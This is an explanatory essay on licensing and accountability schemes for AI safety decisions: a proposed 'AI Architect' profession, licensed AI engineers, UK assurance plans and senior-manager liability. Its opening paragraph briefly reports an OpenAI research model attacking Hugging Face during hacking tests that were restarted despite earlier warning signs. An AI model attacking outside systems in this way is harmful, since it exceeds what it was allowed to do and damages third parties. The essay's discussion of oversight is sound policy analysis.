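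Outside evaluators who tested only finished models would have struggled to prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the main model involved was still a research project. They would have needed access to OpenAI's incident logs and the power to question the staff who saw the first signs in May. Even then, someone inside OpenAI would have had to decide on 8 July whether to restart the tests. An outside review could have made that person more careful, but only if the company had given them the authority to say no.

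## Proposals for a licensed AI profession

No law required a named person to approve OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on 8 July 2026. Several proposals would make licensed professionals responsible for decisions about AI safety, and those who approved a system carelessly could lose their livelihood. One proposal would license a small group of people to approve certain systems, and another would license everyone who builds commercial AI. The UK government has begun with a voluntary scheme for people who check AI. The United States tried something similar for software engineers in 2013, when it introduced a licensing exam, but hardly anyone took it.

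### What makes a profession statutory

In a statutory profession, legislation regulates how members behave. *Statutory Professions in AI governance and their consequences for explainable AI* (NiFhaolain, Hines and Nallur, 2023) describes the usual elements. Members must register with a regulatory body, which checks their education when they join and often afterwards. They must follow a code of conduct. If they break it, the body can discipline them and, usually together with a court, stop them from practising. Some professions also require indemnity insurance, which compensates people harmed by a member's mistakes even if the member could not afford to pay.

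The code takes precedence over the employer's instructions. An in-house solicitor effectively has only one client. But in England and Wales, the professional principles that protect the wider public prevail if they conflict with that client's interests.

Disasters have often led to stricter rules. In *Why the software industry needs a lot of regulation*, Warden (2026) writes that California began licensing civil engineers after the St Francis Dam failed in 1928 and killed around 400 people. In its *Consultation on the Architects Code of Conduct and Practice Analysis Report*, the UK's Architects Registration Board (ARB) cites the Grenfell Tower disaster as one reason for rewriting its code.

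Members of existing professions keep their professional duties when they work on AI. CCAB's draft *statement to the accountancy profession on the ethical use of artificial intelligence*, published in June 2026, reminds accountants of their ethical obligations when they develop, deploy or use AI tools. An accountant who helps to build a credit-scoring tool therefore has a professional duty that a data scientist on the same team does not have.

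### An AI Architect who signs off

NiFhaolain and colleagues propose a new statutory profession, with the working title "AI Architect". Legislation would require a member to sign off certain AI systems. Most people who work on AI would not need to join. The architect would have tasks throughout the system's life:

| Stage | AI Architect's task |
|---|---|
| Planning | Assess human rights issues |
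| Preparing data | Ensure that data policies and standards are working |
| Building the model | Check whether the information it uses could breach regulations |
| Before release | Certify the model |
| In use | Monitor compliance and certify explanations of the system's decisions |

An architect would also oversee substantial changes to the system or to the setting where people use it.

Suppose the data scientist who doubted the stroke tool had been its AI Architect. When her manager told her to submit the risk file unchanged, she would have had to withhold her certificate until the company tested the tool at more hospitals. If she had signed anyway and the tool had missed strokes as she predicted, her regulator could have struck her off and patients could have sued her for negligence. In either case she would have had to justify her decision to the satisfaction of other experts.

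NiFhaolain and colleagues also want to protect architects from dismissal for doing their duty, and suggest that courts could treat any attempt as wrongful dismissal. They contrast this with companies' ethics leads, whom an employer can make redundant and whose guidelines it can rewrite. The protection would help most in an open dispute. It would be harder to prove that a company had denied an architect a promotion, or given her next project to someone more compliant, because she had done her duty.

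One suggestion is that an architect could fulfil the EU AI Act's human oversight requirements. The role fits them poorly because the Act's overseers supervise a system while it is in use, whereas the architect's most important decision comes before release. EU lawmakers would probably have to add a separate requirement for the architect's certificate.

### What Ireland's 229 professions show

To support their proposal, NiFhaolain and colleagues surveyed the 229 regulated professions that an EU database lists for Ireland and found that 69 require indemnity insurance. They sorted these 69 into three areas of risk (health, safety and rights), which AI laws also aim to protect. They argue that society requires insurance from people who can do serious damage, and that AI developers can do damage of the same kind.

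The number 69 is less impressive than it looks, because 42 of the entries are branches of medicine, from anaesthesiology to rheumatology. If medicine counted as one profession, and the uninsured entries included no more of its branches, the share would halve:

69 ÷ 229 ≈ 30%

28 ÷ 188 ≈ 15%

The categories are broad. "Rights" includes property rights, so auctioneers, letting agents and estate agents all qualify. Of the regulated professions, 160 do not require insurance, so a case for regulating AI developers does not automatically justify requiring them to carry insurance.

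The survey shows that Ireland has an established legal model for occupations whose mistakes can seriously harm people, but not that the model reduces harm, because it doesn't compare results with and without regulation. NiFhaolain and colleagues suggest comparing AI projects that had an architect with projects that ended in human rights breaches, which would be a better test. A government could collect this evidence while introducing the profession gradually, starting with the AI that public bodies buy, as they propose.

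### A licence for everyone who builds AI

Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, would license far more people by requiring AI engineers to hold a licence to build commercial products. She points to the hundreds of AI tools that developers produced during the COVID-19 pandemic, some of which went from design to use within four weeks. A review of 62 models for diagnosing patients or predicting the course of their illness found none fit for clinical use. Sharma blames poor engineering, including unsuitable data and basic errors in testing, and the decision to sell unfinished products to desperate hospitals.

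Under the proposal, a federal licensing body would have both engineers and members of the public on its board. It would set educational requirements, write technical and ethical rules, and discipline engineers who broke them. It would also decide which work needs a licence. Training a model would need one, but the board would have to consider whether collecting the data or testing the model should too. Academic researchers and open-source contributors could remain outside the scheme.

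A licence would also change how courts treat malpractice claims. American judges have generally refused to recognise malpractice by computer specialists, partly because no licensing law or enforceable professional code binds them. Sharma expects licensed engineers to owe a duty to people outside the contract, such as a patient harmed by a tool that a hospital bought. Engineers could not contract out of that duty.

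In return, engineers would gain the protection of "customary care". A jury in an ordinary negligence case may ignore what is normal in an industry, but in a malpractice case it must judge the defendant by what competent members of the profession do, based on testimony from other experts. An engineer who followed accepted practice would therefore have a strong defence even if the system later failed.

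The same rules could help an engineer refuse an order. A hospital can't make a doctor see twice as many patients if this would compromise their care, and in *Setting a Higher Bar*, Sharma (2023) thinks engineers could resist unsafe deadlines on similar grounds. Sharma adds that employers would probably pay for engineers' malpractice insurance, as hospitals do for doctors. A company that ordered careless work could then face higher costs.

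But a standard of customary care is only as strict as what most developers already do. If most of them test stroke tools at five hospitals, an engineer who tests at one has little defence, and the data scientist has a rule to show her manager. If most test at only one, the careless engineer is probably not liable and the data scientist has no such rule. In an ordinary negligence case, a jury could at least decide that the whole industry was careless.

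Sharma recognises that professions sometimes lower their own standards or fail to enforce them. US medical boards, for example, lack the money and staff to monitor doctors properly. She recommends generous public funding, more openness about discipline, and possibly giving enforcement to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. These safeguards would make self-regulation more credible, but they would depend on the government expertise that she hopes licensing can partly replace.

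### Engineers and the British plan

The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI that directly affects public safety to meet the standards of professional engineering licensure. This rule would clearly cover the maker of a self-driving car, but it would be harder to apply to a hiring tool, which can treat thousands of people unfairly without endangering anyone. NSPE represents licensed engineers, who might gain work from such a rule.

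In the UK, BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, recommends compulsory professional registration for AI practitioners, ideally with chartered status. The government's plans, set out in its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), are voluntary and cover people who assess AI systems, not those who build them. The roadmap estimates that the assurance industry employs about 12,500 people but finds the quality of their services unclear. Certificates in AI assurance exist, but the national accreditation service has not accredited any of the organisations that issue them.

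The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individuals, certifying the methods they use, and accrediting their firms. It chose to start with individuals because standards for methods and firms are still immature. It warns that certifying a testing method could imply that experts agree on it when they do not. It also thinks an immediate move to a regulated professional body "may be premature".

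In June 2026 the government launched a consortium to prepare for the new profession, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. BCS leads it, and the other members include the national accreditation service, the British Standards Institution and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation. In its first year it is supposed to produce a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework, and a guide to the information that assessors need from their clients. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* describes a professional register as a likely way for members of the profession to show that they follow the code. Certification could come later, perhaps starting with AI auditors.

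The work was still under way in September, when techUK's *One year on* (2026) reported that the industry had no agreed skills framework and no professional body to uphold standards. It also reported that investors, insurers and buyers of AI increasingly wanted evidence that systems are safe. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro?* (2025) had examined whether such pressures could help turn AI assurance into a profession. Computer Weekly's *Ada Lovelace use market forces to professionalise AI assurance* explains that relying on these pressures instead of formal regulation would require organisations to create shared definitions and practices.

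A voluntary code could help a hospital choose between two auditors, and might have helped employers in New York do the same. It would not stop an expelled auditor from working for a client who didn't care about the register. The data scientist would gain nothing from it, because she builds the tool rather than assessing other companies' products.

### The software engineers who did not want a licence

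Licensing boards in almost every US state restrict who may use the word "engineering", so the spread of the job title "software engineer" made a dispute likely. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and the IEEE Computer Society set up a joint committee on the profession in 1993, according to Communications of the ACM. In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers.

In May 1999 the ACM's governing council passed a motion, printed in Communications of the ACM, opposing licensing as premature and ineffective against poor software. It preferred to support research and identify good practice. The council also appointed John Knight and Nancy Leveson to lead a study of safety-critical software that would consider every option for protecting the public, not only licensing. *Should Software Engineers Be Licensed?*, in Communications of the ACM, sets out the questions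 they examined, such as whether licensing would be practical and whether it would protect anyone. The IEEE supported licensing, according to *Licensing Professional Software Engineers* in Communications of the ACM, though both organisations had dissenters.

Supporters of licensing software engineers obtained a national exam in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five annual sittings, according to NCEES, the council that runs US engineering exams. NSPE's *NCEES Ends Software Engineering PE Exam* (2018) reports that the exam had 15 first-time candidates in April 2017, while the chemical engineering exam had 317. NCEES dropped the software exam after April 2019. Its director of exam services, Tim Miller, explained that it is hard to attract candidates when state boards don't regulate the profession.

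The exam's failure is weak evidence against a compulsory licence, because people had little reason to study for a difficult qualification they didn't need for work. The failure is a more serious warning for the UK, whose voluntary scheme will need employers and clients to care about membership.

Canada's experience shows the limits of protecting a title. NiFhaolain and colleagues report that every province and territory reserves the title "software engineer", but each regulates the work under its own law. Engineers Canada, the national engineering body, has found this troublesome because software engineering overlaps with ordinary software development, and someone who uses the title "developer" may do much the same work. To prevent companies from avoiding an AI licence by changing job titles, the licence would have to cover a defined act, such as certifying a high-risk system for sale.

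### Can examiners agree on the answers?

A licensing exam needs answers that the examiners agree on. The law professor Bryan Choi has suggested treating software developers as professionals in malpractice cases, but he doubts that the same standard suits AI engineers, because their field is new and lacks consensus. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), sees the appeal of licensing but has never thought it feasible.

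Sharma replies that licensing would help to create the missing standards. An earlier contributor to Communications of the ACM made the same case for software, arguing that licensing forces a field to define and organise its knowledge. Sharma adds that medicine and law also leave much to judgement, and that their first standards ruled out only the worst practices.

Her reply is convincing for basic competence, because examiners could fail a candidate who tested a model on the same scans used to train it. But they could not mark an answer right or wrong on how many missed strokes are acceptable, which even the draft European standard on risk management leaves to the provider. A licence could still require the person who signs to record the chosen limit, the reasons for it and any evidence that the tool fails to meet it. That would make dishonest or careless approval easier to punish, though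 two honest professionals might still reach different decisions.

### One signature for thousands of people's work

In 1981, walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City collapsed, killing 114 people. The principal engineer had approved an unsafe change to the design and assumed that a colleague would catch any mistake. He later argued that each engineer was responsible only for their own part. Sharma reports that a committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers disagreed and found that the engineer whose seal approves the final design is responsible for all its structural elements. She wants a similar rule for AI, covering everything from the choice of data to the final tests.

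An AI system is harder to approve than a walkway, because no standard calculation shows whether a large model will behave safely. The person who signs must rely on statements from other teams. Suppose there are 20 such statements, and each has a 99 percent chance of being correct. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 are correct is:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

The signatory would therefore approve at least one false statement almost one time in five. If independent checks caught 90 percent of the false statements, each statement would have a 99.9 percent chance of being correct or corrected, and the chance of approving at least one false statement would fall to about 2 percent. A signature is valuable only if the signatory has the staff, time and access to make such checks.

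NiFhaolain and colleagues expect architects to specialise, as doctors have. One might certify the data and another the finished model, with a senior architect responsible for how the parts fit together. Dividing the work this way would make it manageable, but it could recreate the problem of many hands unless the senior architect had to look for evidence the specialists had missed or not passed on, like the early warnings at OpenAI.

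### Could the signatory become a scapegoat?

A company could appoint an inexperienced architect, rush her into signing and let her take the blame after an accident, making her a "moral crumple zone". NiFhaolain and colleagues stress that an architect's personal responsibility should not absolve the company. The law would have to keep the company fully liable for damages and fines, and require architects to have enough experience for the systems they approve. It should also deal with companies that look for a more compliant architect after the first refuses, for example by requiring the second to read the first's written reasons and send them to the regulator with her own certificate.

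Insurance would also affect incentives. If the employer pays the premium and the insurer pays the damages, an architect may have little money at stake. She could still lose her licence, so the regulator would need to investigate doubtful approvals before anyone suffered harm.

### Closed shops and small companies

Licensing can protect licence holders more than the public. Nearly a third of American workers are in licensed occupations, and Sharma concedes that some of the rules are hard to defend. On average, cosmetologists need ten times as many days of training as emergency medical technicians. Doctors on state boards have used their control to restrict entry to medicine. Readers who commented on Schneier's article expected AI engineers to restrict entry to their profession in a similar way, leading to high prices for customers.

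Sharma would give non-practising members as many seats on the licensing board as practising engineers, and would have competition authorities watch for rules that merely keep rivals out. She also argues that licensing individuals is better for competition than licensing companies, because engineers could take their licences to start-ups and use them to reassure investors.

The cost of licensing depends mainly on who needs a licence. Black Marble's blog post *You need a license to touch that (revised 18 years on)* reproduces 1996 figures showing that 18 percent of US engineering graduates were licensed. Most of the others worked under a licensed engineer or were working towards a licence. The post also cites the software writer Steve McConnell's estimate that only 5 to 10 percent of software engineers needed a licence. In a company with 200 developers, that would mean 10 to 20 licences, whereas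 Sharma's proposal could require closer to 200. A three-person start-up could hire an outside architect for each release, as some general practices in England may hire an outside safety officer. Licensing only some engineers is easier to justify until there is evidence that licensing everyone would prevent more harm.

### Work that moves abroad, and code that AI writes

Some of Schneier's readers also warned that AI development would move to countries without licensing. This would seriously weaken a law that licensed only the people who build AI within the country. A law could instead require a licensed architect's certificate before anyone sells or uses a high-risk system in the country. A developer in Singapore would then need the same certificate as one in Dublin. But this would not prevent accidents during development abroad, and it would be difficult to enforce against someone who downloads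 a model and runs it privately.

AI now writes much of the code at leading AI companies, which creates another difficulty for Sharma's proposal. If an unlicensed manager asks an AI agent to build a hiring tool, it is unclear whether the manager has practised engineering, and who has committed malpractice if the tool is biased. The licensing board Sharma proposes could update its definition of engineering, but it might have to do so often.

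The AI Architect proposal is better suited to this change because it makes the person who approves the system responsible for it, whoever or whatever wrote the code. The architect would still have to approve much more code than she could read. She might use other AI systems to inspect it and then trust their reports too readily, as doctors in the automation bias experiments trusted wrong advice. Her regulator could test for this by planting known faults in a sample of files and counting how many she found.

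### Making executives answer instead

Another way to create personal responsibility is to place duties on the managers who control the money and the launch date. The UK introduced such a regime for banks in 2016. Regulators must approve people before they take the most senior roles, and each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can fine or ban the manager, but it must show that they failed to take steps someone in their position could reasonably have taken.

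The regime already covers decisions about technology. In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many unable to use their accounts properly. The Prudential Regulation Authority, a UK financial regulator, later fined TSB's former chief information officer for not doing enough to supervise the outsourced work. It did not have to prove that he had written or tested any of the software.

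| | AI Architect | Licensed AI engineer | Senior manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | A few people who approve systems | Most people who build commercial AI | A few executives |
| Main qualification | Ability to judge the evidence | Competence in building AI | Fitness to run that part of the business |
| Main power | Withhold approval | Refuse work that breaks professional rules | Pay for tests or delay the launch |
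| Main personal risk | Loss of licence; negligence claims | Loss of licence; malpractice claims | Fine or ban from senior roles |

A similar regime for AI companies could start sooner than a new profession, because it needs no degree course, exam or agreement on how to test a model. It would also put pressure on the people who can fix the problem. A law could start with the four internal roles in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and make their holders personally accountable to the regulator.

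Executives usually can't judge whether a company has tested on the right scans, so they depend on what their staff tell them. "Reasonable steps" is a vague standard, and a manager who makes a poor decision may still meet it by keeping good records. The data scientist's manager would be more attentive, but the data scientist would have no power to stop him.

Lawmakers could combine duties for executives with a small profession of AI Architects. The head of product would have to take reasonable steps to make the stroke tool safe, and the company could not sell it without an architect's certificate. If the architect refused, the head of product could pay for tests at more hospitals or abandon the launch. If he hired another architect to sign the same evidence, he would have to explain to the regulator why that was a reasonable step.
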